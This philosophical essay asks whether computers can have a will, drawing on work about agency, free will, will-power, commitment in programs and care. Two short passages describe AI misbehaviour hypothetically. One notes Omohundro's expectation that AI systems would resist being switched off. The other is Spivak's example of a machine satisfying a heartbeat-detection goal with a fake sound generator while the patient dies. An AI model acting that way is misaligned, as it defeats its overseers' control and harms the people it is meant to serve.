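### Goals that someone else set

Isabella's designers chose the party, just as passengers choose where a driverless taxi goes. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, provide a way to ask how much this matters. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

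1. Representation: detecting features of its surroundings, its own state and the actions available to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: estimating how much each available action is worth.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on that basis.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out a series of actions over time.
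6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

Sponge larvae have limited agency. They swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but they can't plan. Chai and Railton attribute similarly limited agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts work when it detects enough dust. Both use information and energy to get something done, unlike a grain of sand that a current happens to carry along the same path.

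A system can have any of the first six capacities even if its goals come from outside. The second requires that it has or acquires goals, and a taxi acquires one when a passenger names a street. Such goals only partly limit its autonomy. The passenger doesn't choose the lanes or tell the taxi when to brake, and couldn't do so fast enough to avoid an accident. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free to choose only subgoals and plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this limit, since people and other animals also revise their final goals.

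AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that a system can do much independently without setting its own final goal. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input from its training. It discovered moves that no one had taught it and learned to evaluate positions for itself, but its goal was still to win, as its developers had specified.

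van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead propose a model that can serve as a threshold for counting as an artificial agent at all. The two approaches may disagree less about the facts than about the word "agent". A soldier who follows orders all day is plainly an agent, though someone else sets his goals. But like Turing's clerk, he could also refuse, and a taxi that lacked this ability would have a lower profile than the soldier even if it drove better than he did.

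### Choice in a deterministic program

A program with no random element can do only one thing from any exact state of its memory, so even if it has desires, it may seem that it never really chooses. List's three conditions for free will are acting on beliefs and desires, having alternatives, and controlling one's actions, and a deterministic program would seem to fail the second.

It does fairly well on the third. List holds that a mental state controls an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens. When he votes in a committee, his intention to vote yes explains why he raises his arm. He would keep his arm down without that intention, and with it he would still raise his arm if circumstances were slightly different. The robot's second list passes this test. If we delete DOOR OPEN, the robot stops pushing, and if we keep it but repaint the walls, the robot still pushes.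 The exact voltages in its circuits are a worse explanation, because the robot would also have pushed with slightly different voltages.

List argues that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose a delivery robot wants to reach a house and believes that the left and right roads are equally fast. In a tie, it checks the last digit of its clock and goes left if the digit is even. A complete description of its memory includes the clock and so allows only one outcome. A description of its beliefs and desires leaves the clock out and allows both outcomes. List argues that the second description is the relevant one for free will because agents, not circuits, make choices.

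One might object that this only ignores the details that determine the outcome. A tossed coin could also land either way if we leave out its speed and spin. List can reply that the coin's possibilities don't help us explain anything as a choice. When we explain why someone voted for one party, we assume that they had several options, compared them, and picked one. We couldn't explain voting or shopping this way without that assumption, and he thinks the same is true of what some AI systems do.

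A harder case is one in which the agent's beliefs and desires decisively favour one option, as when the robot believes that the left road is much faster. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he insists that he could order wine. Martin Luther is supposed to have told his accusers that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to abandon his values. On this view, an option can remain possible even when the agent has decisive reasons against it. This is a natural way to speak about Luther, but it is less clear what it means for a robot whose program always takes the faster road, unless the robot's choice follows from its evaluation of both roads and would change if that evaluation did.

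None of the three conditions requires an agent to keep to its decision, although that is also part of having a will.

### Does will depend on who is looking?

List judges whether a system meets his conditions by asking whether we explain it best as an agent that makes choices. This seems to make free will depend on the person doing the explaining. List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them perfectly well as mechanisms. He is more willing to attribute it to a system so complex that a mechanical explanation is impossible in practice. But an engineer with better tools might find such an explanation easily. If someone found a short mechanical explanation of a complicated AI system, the system would seem to lose its free will without changing.

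List anticipates part of this objection. Daniel Dennett, whose method he adapts, sometimes wrote as if anything we can usefully treat as an agent is one. For List, successfully explaining something's behaviour by treating it as an agent is only evidence that it is one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think their explanations create it.

This makes free will a real feature of the system, and we could be wrong about which systems have it. But it also raises the question of what a good explanation is evidence for. A licence is evidence that someone can drive, but we can describe that ability without mentioning the licence. List needs a similar description of agency that doesn't mention explanation, and Fodor and Butlin offer such descriptions. It doesn't depend on the observer whether a robot has one list that follows its camera and another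 that directs its planning, or whether it learns from its failures. An account of this kind makes List's view more convincing. It also means that a chess program might have a very simple form of agency, even though we can explain its moves without mentioning agency.

### No general shortcut

Mechanisms also seem to threaten free will because someone who understood one completely could predict everything it did. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that even a deterministic decision-maker can't in general predict its own decisions faster than it can make them.

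He considers "deciders", which are programs that answer yes or no. Each has a time limit, and we count silence at the end of it as a no. We can number the deciders and the questions and put all the answers in a table, which begins like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

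Suppose a general method could work out any answer in the table within the time limit. We could then write a contrary decider that uses the method to find decider 1's answer to question 1 and gives the opposite, then does the same for decider 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal. Its first three answers are no, yes and no. It finishes within the time limit, so it must have a row in the table, say row 50. But then on question 50 it has to give the opposite of its own answer. No program can do that, so there is no such method. Any method that always predicts correctly must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

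The result is stronger without a time limit. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Lloyd infers that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary decider will ever reach a decision.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. We don't know what we will decide until we have thought it through, and this would be so even if physics had settled the outcome long ago. A thermostat is too simple to model itself, so it can't have this sense of freedom. A computer's operating system can run any program and keep track of its own use of memory, so Lloyd thinks it meets the criteria, though he doesn't suggest that it is conscious.

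The theorem rules out a quick method of prediction that works for *all* deciders, but many particular deciders are easy to predict. For years Lloyd studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that he might order anything, while his wife knew that he would have the half plate of chiles rellenos. The theorem also concerns the number of steps a prediction takes, not the time, so a faster computer could run through all the steps of someone's deliberation and finish before they did.

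Speed also probably has little to do with freedom. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook called John who makes an omelette with maple syrup because he is remembering his late Canadian wife. During the night, scientists scan his flat and lock the scan in a safe with a computer, which simulates the next morning and correctly predicts the omelette. If the simulation threatens John's freedom, it does so whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

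Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to go through something corresponding to John's memories of his wife. If every successful prediction has to reproduce the thoughts that led to his choice, then those thoughts are in a good sense the source of the choice, and the computer has only simulated John making it a second time. They conjecture that most computations are like this, so that a machine able to reproduce the results of any program would usually have to imitate it step by step. Standard textbook designs for such machines work this way, but they could not prove that every such machine must.

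If the conjecture is true, it supports the realisation claim, because a deterministic program could then be the source of its own choices. But the conjecture applies to sensible and foolish programs alike, so a robot that reasoned at length but badly about what to have for breakfast could be just as hard to predict as John.

### The right kind of computation

Treating desires as parts of a program is a good way to defend the realisation claim, but it means giving up the sufficiency and identity claims. Even if Isabella ran on a poor language model, invited some guests twice and announced the wrong date, she would still have a goal that the program stores, plans for and returns to after interruptions. A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician turns each statement it receives into a proof, but nothing in it functions as a desire. Making it ten times faster wouldn't change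 this. Adding a second list and a planning program might, even if they slowed it down and introduced mistakes.

Quality does matter somewhat. Fodor's third condition requires the generalisations of everyday psychology to be largely true of a system. If Isabella's actions had no more to do with parties than with anything else, we would have no reason to call the sentence about a party a desire. An agent therefore has to plan at least fairly well for its states to count as desires. Toddlers and dogs meet this low standard, but the theorem prover's excellent proofs don't help it do so.

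Quality matters more in Butlin's criterion, which requires that an agent be able to improve. No functional theory comes closer to the idea that a will consists in computing well. But the improvement has to be towards a goal. A robot can get better at opening doors only because something in it, or in its training, already defines success as an open door.

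## Is willing something more than reaching the right verdict?

Suppose a robot already has the goal of opening a door and works out correctly that it should push. According to the identity claim, reaching this verdict well is all there is to exercising a will. This is hard to believe because people often know what would be best and do something else, and they sometimes have to choose when neither option is better.

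### Keeping a resolution

Philosophers have traditionally identified weakness of will with akrasia, which is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. A man who thinks he should give up meat but orders a steak is akratic. He has reached the right verdict by his own standards but acted against it. If willing were just reaching the right verdict, nothing would be wrong with his will.

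Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, argues that this man may not be weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and never meant to give up meat, we would call him odd, but if he had vowed to give it up and kept giving in, we would call him weak-willed. For Holton, a resolution is an intention meant to defeat desires that the agent expects to have later, and weakness of will is giving up a resolution unreasonably because of those desires. Giving up can also be reasonable. If someone resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and became desperately thirsty on the first, it would be stubborn to carry on.

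A weak-willed person may still be doing what they currently judge best, because temptation can change their judgment. One explanation is that people discount later rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so that a reward of size A that is D hours away feels worth about A/(1 + D). Suppose a student could go to the pub at eight, which is worth 4, or finish an essay by eleven, which is worth 10. At three in the afternoon, the pub feels worth 4/6, or 0.67, and the essay 10/9, or 1.11, so the student resolves to work. At eight, the pub feels worth 4 and the essay only 10/4, or 2.5, so a student who recalculates then will go to the pub, even though the arithmetic is correct both times.

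A defender of the identity claim can argue that the fault lies in how the student discounts. An agent that discounted rewards by the same percentage for each hour of delay would never change its ranking as eight o'clock approached, so perhaps the student computes badly after all. But even with the desires they have, the student can still finish the essay by sticking to the resolution.

Humeans explain how people keep a resolution by adding another desire or belief. A smoker might strongly want to be a resolute person, or might believe that if she smokes this cigarette she will never give up. Holton accepts that such states help, but doubts that they fully explain it. Many people give up only after several attempts, so the belief is often false. And if one desire simply outweighed another, resisting a cigarette shouldn't feel like such hard work. He proposes a separate faculty of will-power,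 which takes effort, tires with use and grows stronger with practice. It works mainly by blocking reconsideration. The smoker can remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it, but once she starts weighing those reasons again she has suspended the resolution and will probably smoke.

Walter Mischel's experiments with young children fit this account quite well. A child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children who could see the cookies gave up much sooner, though Mischel had expected the sight to help them wait. The ones who lasted longest covered their eyes, sang to themselves or made up games, and one took a nap.

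The evidence that will-power tires is weaker. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. Holton warned that such findings were recent and open to other interpretations. In 2016, a joint test by 23 laboratories found almost no effect. Holton's claim about reconsideration doesn't depend on will-power tiring.

If Holton is right about reconsideration, a person can exercise her will by *not* computing. This raises a worry about rationality, since it would be strange if people could give themselves a reason to do something merely by resolving to do it. Holton answers that a resolution is a reason against reopening the question. If the smoker does reopen it, her resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may conclude that she should smoke. Holton imagines a perverse god who punishes everyone who gets a long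 division right. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid long division.

Holton's account doesn't cover every case in which willing is distinct from reaching a verdict. Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, describes a man, Jones, who feels an unexpected desire for a drink, judges on the spot that he should refuse it, and refuses. Jones has made no resolution, so there is nothing for him to avoid reconsidering. Henden concludes that we also need will-power to act on our present judgements, which the man with the steak fails to do.

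### Several systems and one body

The gap between verdict and action is easier to explain if a mind contains more than one system that reaches verdicts. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* draws on neuroscience and reinforcement learning theory to describe three such systems, which it calls hardwired, deliberative and habitual. The hardwired system approaches rewards and avoids threats automatically. The deliberative system imagines sequences of actions and adds up their likely rewards and punishments, as a chess player does. The habitual system stores how well each action has turned out before, so a commuter doesn't have to compare every route home each evening.

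Experimenters can distinguish habit from deliberation by making a reward less desirable. They train an animal to work for a food, then overfeed it that food. If the animal stops working, it was deliberating about the result. If it continues, it was acting out of habit, relying on the stored value of the action.

Each system also estimates how accurate its own valuation is for the current problem, and the system with the highest estimate alone controls the choice. Suppose a woman walks home past a burger bar. Her deliberative system gives cooking at home a value of 7 and a burger 4. Her habitual system gives cooking 3 and the burger 6, and its accuracy estimate is higher because she has taken this walk hundreds of times. The habitual system therefore takes control and she buys the burger, even though the highest value either system assigned was the 7 for cooking.

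*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* concludes that nobody can act against their strongest desire at the time, because once a system has won, the agent does whatever that system values most. This conclusion depends on counting the winning system's valuation as the agent's desire. Someone who thinks the woman really wanted to cook will describe the same events as a failure of self-control. But the paper allows that people can control desires that are very strong but not their strongest, and that they do this best if they understand how the systems compete. For example, the woman might walk home by an unfamiliar street, where there are fewer cues to trigger her habit.

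An account of this kind supports the realisation claim, because it explains akrasia using only computation. It gives little support to the identity claim, because every part can work well and the woman can still fail to do what she thinks best. The deliberative system may have worked out the best action perfectly, the habitual system may have output its stored values correctly, and choosing the system with the best record may be an excellent policy overall.

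### The toxin puzzle

In weakness of will, people can't do what they judge best. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a hypothetical case where someone can't even form an intention that would clearly benefit them. A billionaire offers you a million dollars, to be paid in the morning, if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you can change your mind after you've been paid.

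If the million is worth 1,000 and the illness −10, then intending to drink and drinking is worth 990, never intending to drink is worth 0, and intending to drink but then changing your mind is worth the most, at 1,000. But a good calculator reasons backwards from the afternoon. By then the money will be either in the bank or not, and drinking can only make you ill, so you won't drink. You know this at midnight, and it's hard to intend to do something you are sure you won't do, so the good calculator ends up with 0.

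Kavka rules out the obvious workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or signing a contract that would ruin you if you didn't drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention simply by deciding to.

David Gauthier disagreed. He thought we should assess the whole course of action, and a person who forms the intention and carries it out gets 990, while the backward reasoner gets nothing. He defends such a view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), among other places. As Holton summarises it, if forming the intention is rational and requires not revising it later, then not revising it is rational too, so you should drink. Levy replies in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a rational intention does not make the action rational in this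 way.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman sided with the backward reasoner, holding that it can't be rational to go through with an action that by then can only leave you worse off. At most, it might be rational to make yourself irrational. He also thought that people should often stick to their intentions when tempted, and he distinguished the two cases by how the agent will later feel. A student who gives in and goes to the pub will wish they had stayed in, but someone who keeps the million and pours away the toxin won't regret it.

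Holton thinks that if you reopen the question in the afternoon, you should certainly decide not to drink, but he is less sure that you should reopen it. Toxin offers are so rare that nobody has useful habits for dealing with them. If such offers were the only way to get food, parents would teach their children never to reconsider this kind of intention, and the habit would seem sensible. Some everyday cases have a similar structure. If you help me move house on Saturday in return for my help on Sunday, I will have what I want by Saturday night. But if you expect me to reconsider then, you won't help me.

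The puzzle seems to count against the identity claim, because the verdict that intending to drink is worthwhile is correct but doesn't produce the intention. A defender can answer that intentions instead follow the verdict about whether to *drink*, which is against drinking. On this reading, Kavka's case supports a close connection between willing and judging, since it suggests that we can't intend whatever we like.

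A machine might do better than a person if the billionaire inspects programs instead of brains. A program that recalculates every afternoon gets 0, while one with a line of code that commits it to drinking gets 990. If the program writes this line itself at midnight, Gauthier could call that a decision, while Bratman could say it is more like hiring the hypnotist. The answer depends on whether the program still governs its action in the afternoon or has only arranged for something to happen to it.

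### When the reasons run out

In the toxin puzzle, it is clear which action is better at each moment. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, is interested in cases where neither option is better and yet it would be wrong to toss a coin. Her simplest example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie when all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both and find that neither does. To see whether they are equally good, you add whipped cream to the pie and taste again. You might then accept all three of these claims:

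1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.

If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Pie with cream is better than plain pie, so it would also be better than the sorbet. But it isn't, so the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good, even though neither is better. This reasoning, called the small-improvement argument, also applies to someone choosing between philosophy and law, who may find that a slightly higher salary in law doesn't settle the choice.

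An agent that follows expected utility theory can't accept all three claims. If it gives the sorbet and the pie a utility of 7 each and the cream adds 0.1, it must choose the pie with cream over the sorbet. Someone who thinks the sorbet and the plain pie were tied could say that this choice is correct and that our palates are too crude to notice the difference. Chang replies that we can make the improvement bigger, with a second dollop and some cinnamon, and that people have a good deal of authority over what tastes better to them.

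Another explanation is vagueness. It may be unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has. Philosophers such as John Broome think it may likewise be unsettled whether the sorbet is better than the pie. Suppose that on different acceptable ways of making "tastier" precise, the sorbet scores anywhere from 6 to 8, while the plain pie scores 7 and the pie with cream 7.3. Some of these ways put the sorbet ahead of both pies and others put it behind both. The sorbet is then not definitely better, not definitely worse and not definitely equal, though on each precise meaning it is one of the three. This explains why we are reluctant to call the options tied, and it doesn't require a special role for the will. Chang objects that if the matter were merely unsettled, we could settle it however we liked, and choosing a career would not be hard. This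 objection seems too quick, because a person can find it agonising to settle something arbitrarily when the rest of her life depends on it.

Chang thinks that the two desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. They differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Two B essays can also be on a par, if one is original but badly organised and the other is careful but dull. When options are on a par, she says, the reasons that the world gives us do not settle the choice, but we can create new ones. A woman choosing between philosophy and law might commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. Her commitment makes that excitement a further reason, and she may then have most reason to become a philosopher. If she instead drifted into law because it would please her parents, she would not be irrational, but she would not have made the choice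 her own in the same way.

In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), Chang compares creating a reason to inventing a word. If you stipulate that a nonsense word means the sound of leaves in the wind, then it means that for you, even though no fact obliged you to choose this meaning. Likewise, other reasons don't guide the creation of a reason. Chang adds that people use this power far more often than they notice. A reader on a sofa could go on reading, fold the laundry, or fly abroad to help malnourished children. Before she can compare options, she needs a narrower range of them, and if several ranges are reasonable, she has to put herself in one of them.

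If Chang is right, the identity claim is false, because the best possible reasoner would correctly find two careers on a par and still have some willing left to do. But on her view, a commitment doesn't bind anyone for the future, and the woman can withdraw it a moment later if she finds she is no longer behind it. If nothing favours making the commitment and nothing forbids dropping it, it's hard to see how the commitment can give her *most reason* to do anything. Holton's strong-willed smoker, by contrast, creates no reasons but holds on to what she has decided.

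A program could do something like what Chang describes. When it found two careers on a par, it could select a feature of one, such as intellectual excitement, and give that feature extra weight in later decisions. To a critic, this will look like drifting and then remembering the result, particularly if the program selected the feature at random. Chang would say that the program lacks the commitment of a whole self, but her account of that commitment isn't detailed enough for anyone to tell whether a program could have it.

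### Programs that keep their plans

Holding to a decision is easier to program. Bratman's planning theory, set out in a 1987 book, gives intentions a role that neither beliefs nor desires fill. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he describes how people settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details over time. If you decide on Monday to visit your sister in Leeds at the weekend, you don't yet have to choose a train. But the decision means you have to work out how to get there, and it rules out accepting a dinner invitation for Saturday. It also lets your sister plan her own weekend. None of this would work if you reconsidered the visit every hour.

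AI researchers turned the theory into a design for programs, the belief–desire–intention architecture. In effect, it adds a third list to the robot's lists of how things are and how it wants them to be. The third list holds the goals and plans the robot has committed to. On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs, works on the next step of its current plan, and ignores options that don't fit that plan. It drops an intention when it has achieved it, when it believes it can't achieve it, or when a separate rule triggers reconsideration.

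Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran experiments to find out how often that rule should apply. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. A "bold" agent finished its whole plan before it reconsidered, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent so much time thinking. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had opened up.

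For example, suppose planning takes two seconds, each step takes one, and the nearest hole is ten steps away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 seconds. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 30. If holes last 20 seconds, only the bold agent scores. If they last six, the bold agent keeps moving towards a hole that has closed.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its mind, but it usually can't know this without reconsidering. Commitment helps manage this problem by saving thinking time, so it matters less as thinking gets faster. In this setting, a fast enough computer has no use for a strong will, because if planning took no time, the cautious agent would also arrive after ten seconds and would never miss a better hole.

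### Agents that stop recalculating

Commitment can also help an agent by changing what others do, however fast the agent thinks. In a stag hunt, anyone can catch a hare alone, but a stag is worth more and takes several hunters. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and hunting stags is worth 4 times the share of the population that joins in. If fewer than a quarter are hunting stags, each hunter does better to switch to hares, and soon nobody hunts stags. If three in ten keep hunting stags whatever happens, everyone else does better to join them.

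Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a version of this game with 20 agents on a grid of 400 squares. Their "rational" agents watched how the others moved, estimated which animal each was after, ran 15 simulations of what might happen next, and went for the target with the highest average reward. They did this at every step. A "willed" agent had a target and took whichever action would bring it closest:

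$$\pi_{\text{will}}(s)=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D(s')\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is the next state, and D is the distance from the agent to its target. The formula doesn't include rewards.

Whether willed agents helped the group hunt stags depended on how many hunters a stag required. When two were enough, rational agents did well on their own, and adding willed agents lowered the group's total. With three or four, a few willed agents helped, but too many did harm. With five or six, groups did better the more willed agents they had, and with seven or more, a handful made no difference. In short games at intermediate difficulty, groups did best when every agent held to its target for about half the game and then began to recalculate. The most strong-willed members of a mixed group usually earned less than the flexible ones, so their persistence mainly benefited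 the others.

In these games the experimenters had assigned the targets. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that chose a target for themselves by rational planning and then pursued it without replanning for some time. A stag required four hunters, and the researchers averaged the group's score over 300 games:

| How often the agents replanned | Smaller reward for a stag | Larger reward for a stag |
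|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At every second step | 0.577 | 0.700 |
| At every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Only at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

With the larger reward, agents that decided once and kept to their decision clearly beat those that kept replanning. Huang and colleagues explain that constant replanning makes agents overreact to chance events and abandon a joint hunt too early, whereas a committed agent is predictable, so others can join it. With the smaller reward, commitment lowered the group's score by about a sixth.

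The winning margin may be partly due to the weakness of the rational agents, which assumed that each of the others had a fixed target when the others were also watching and switching. A better planner might have foreseen that changing course would drive away its partners, and stayed on course. Fifteen simulations also give a noisy estimate of the margin. The experiment shows that suspending calculation can beat this kind of calculation, but not that it beats calculation in general.

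### Widening the standard

Results like these suggest a way to rescue the identity claim. We could judge whole programs by how they do over time, as Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does, rather than by whether they reach the best verdict at every moment. The best program for a stag hunt or a slowly changing grid may be one that seldom reconsiders. Holton similarly defends will-power by its long-term benefits. On this standard, the student who stays in and finishes the essay has computed better than the one who recalculates at eight, and strength of will is part of computing well.

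This helps the computationalist because it shows that commitment doesn't have to be a mysterious extra force, and that a designer who cared only about performance could have good reason to build it in. It may also explain why people have it.

But the wider standard makes good willing a kind of good computing, while the identity claim is about all willing, good or bad. On a fast-changing grid, a bold agent sticks to its plan more firmly than any cautious one and scores worse as a result. The man who refuses water out of stubbornness is also exercising his will. If willing were the same thing as computing well, both would show less will, but they seem to show more.

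The sufficiency claim is no more plausible, because an agent on the grid can also do best by having no commitments. When holes open and close every few seconds, the best program is no more committed to its plans than the chess program was. Yet judged over its whole lifetime, it computes as well as any program could in that world.

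## Must an agent care about something, and could a computer care?

A bold agent on the Tileworld grid will cross the whole board to reach a hole, but the outcome neither benefits nor harms the agent. Some philosophers think this separates machines from real agents. They argue that a machine can have a goal, plan for it and hold to the plan without anything mattering to it. If having a will also requires caring about something, then good reasoning and firm commitment are not enough.

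### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland put the objection bluntly when he wrote, in a discussion of what a machine would need to understand ordinary language, that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* retell his story about a friend whose pet white rat usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up inside her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly lowered her jeans and took it out, and passers-by applauded.

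German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident being described was. He thought embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can compromise.

Translation has turned out to be a poor test of whether a computer cares. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that language models can translate with attention to context and explain jokes. Anyone who still accepts Haugeland's premise that translation requires a sense of self has to conclude that these models have one. It seems more likely that people have written enough about embarrassment for a model to learn when to use the word for "bashful" without having any dignity to lose. Haugeland could still be right that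 computers don't give a damn, even if he was wrong about what translation requires.

Margaret Boden, a longtime philosopher of AI, gave a different reason for thinking that computers are indifferent. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (2018), she argued that human caring is based on needs, which people largely share, and that people accept their more individual goals only in relation to those needs. A student might take up running to stay healthy or to make friends. A chess program has no needs that winning could serve, so on this view it never accepts the goal of winning as the student accepts the goal of running. Boden also wrote that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", which The New York Times quoted in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

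Boden used this argument against Steve Omohundro, who expected advanced AI systems to try to preserve themselves. Decoherency's blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes her complaint that he assumed machines can care about their goals. But Omohundro doesn't need that assumption, because a machine built to calculate digits of pi can try to stay switched on so that it can calculate more of them, without caring about anything. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) similarly suggests that robots might do a good deal of harm without human motives. So even if Boden is right that robots don't care, it doesn't follow that they are safe.

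Decoherency also asks why a future AI could not have needs, and what is so special about silicon. The answer depends on what a need is. If a need is anything a thing must have to keep working, then a laptop needs electricity and a tomato plant needs water, though neither seems to care. If a need is something whose absence hurts, then a computer has needs only if it can feel. Boden's argument therefore contains two claims, that caring requires something like life and that it requires feeling, and either could be true without the other.

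### What Turing left out

The mathematician David Spivak argues in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026) that Turing's analysis of human clerks captured their procedure but not their reasons for doing the work. One clerk might have cared about the project the sums were for, another about her family, and another about doing mathematics well.

Spivak doesn't consider this omission a flaw, because Turing's problem had nothing to do with motivation. He argues that a model of the clerk's procedure models only part of the clerk. When machines took over the calculating, the caring stayed with the people who chose the problem, started the machine, interpreted the result and used it.

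Spivak says he has no theory of care yet, but he provisionally describes caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and trying to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. Someone who cares wants to know how the thing is really doing. If the facts show that her measurement has stopped tracking it, or that her goal was mistaken, she changes the measurement or the goal.

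Suppose we put a computer in charge of a patient and tell it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could satisfy this instruction by installing a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat, while the patient dies. A person who cared for the patient would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to the bedside. We could forbid the computer to use sound generators, but it might find another way to satisfy the instruction. Spivak thinks no list of conditions would cover everything the human carer is answerable to, so she doesn't have a complete list that the computer lacks.

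An engineer could reply that the computer's goal should be about the patient, with the heartbeat only as evidence. Suppose the computer gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is alive. It expects to detect a beat 99 times in 100 if the patient is alive and once in 100 if not. When it detects one, the probability rises to about 0.999. If it installed the generator, it would detect a beat whether the patient was alive or dead, so detecting one would leave the probability at 0.9. Installing the generator would not help the patient and would spoil the evidence, so a computer with this goal would not install it if it reasoned well.

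This answers the simplest version of the example well, and it shows that careful reasoning can do some of what Spivak attributes to care. But two computers could make the same inferences without error, even if one had a goal about the patient and the other had a goal about the detector. The goal about the patient also has to define what counts as success. A good nurse may discover that a dying man would rather spend one week at home than three in hospital, and stop trying to prolong his life. A machine of the kind Stuart Russell proposes, which is uncertain about what people want, might discover this too, but its designers would still have given it the aim of finding out.

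Spivak bets that people will one day build "careputers". He imagines an AI that takes responsibility for the servers it runs on. It would seek to know their real condition, regardless of its maintenance targets, and would return its attention to them when they deteriorated, without anyone asking again. He thinks all of this could in principle be computational, but he doesn't know how to specify what would make the AI *want* the servers to be all right. Their decline would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered.

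In animals, he suggests, evolution solved this problem by making feelings hard to ignore or override, because organisms whose warning signals were wrong or easy to ignore did not survive. The solution is imperfect, since someone with toothache can dull the pain with clove oil and leave the tooth to rot. If people care about their health despite such evasions, then a machine's warning signals wouldn't need to be impossible to evade for it to care either.

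Spivak also writes that when he gives up on a session with a language model, the unfinished project stays in the back of his mind and often draws him back later, while the model returns to it only when he prompts it. This alone is weak evidence that the model doesn't care, because a programmer could set a timer to reopen the project every morning, and nobody would think the timer cared. The timer example does suggest that persistence and caring are different, and Spivak grants that computers can now persist toward a goal despite setbacks.

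Spivak compares intelligence to electric current and care to voltage. Power is the product of the two, so a current of ten amps at zero volts delivers no power. If the analogy holds, the sufficiency claim is false, because no amount of intelligence makes up for a lack of care. The realisation claim may well be true, since he allows that a computer of the right kind could care. He also leaves open the possibility that people only conduct care that comes from somewhere else.

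### Reckoning and judgment

According to Haugeland, Hobbes's remark that reason is nothing but reckoning was the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith took up the word "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well. He contrasted it with "judgment", which is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for what they do.

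A census clerk's work can illustrate the difference between reckoning and judgment. The clerk adds up how many people live at each address, which is reckoning. Then the clerk comes to a boy who alternates weeks between his parents' homes. The form has no box for him, so he could be counted twice or not at all. The clerk is using judgment if they see that the form doesn't fit the family, decide where the boy belongs, and are prepared to defend that decision.

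Smith uses "registering" the world to mean dividing it into things such as "people" and "addresses". In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) summarise his view that every way of registering the world is partial, and that to care is to take responsibility for how one has registered it and to stand by that, sometimes at great sacrifice. They cite him in support of the view that algorithmic systems can't genuinely care.

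A language model can easily point out the problem with the boy, so judgment must involve more than noticing that a form doesn't fit. The model seems to lack a stake in the answer. The clerk may feel ashamed of a careless decision or lose her job over it. We could cut a machine's power for an hour whenever it was wrong, but this would be bad for the machine only if having power already mattered to it.

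### Staying alive

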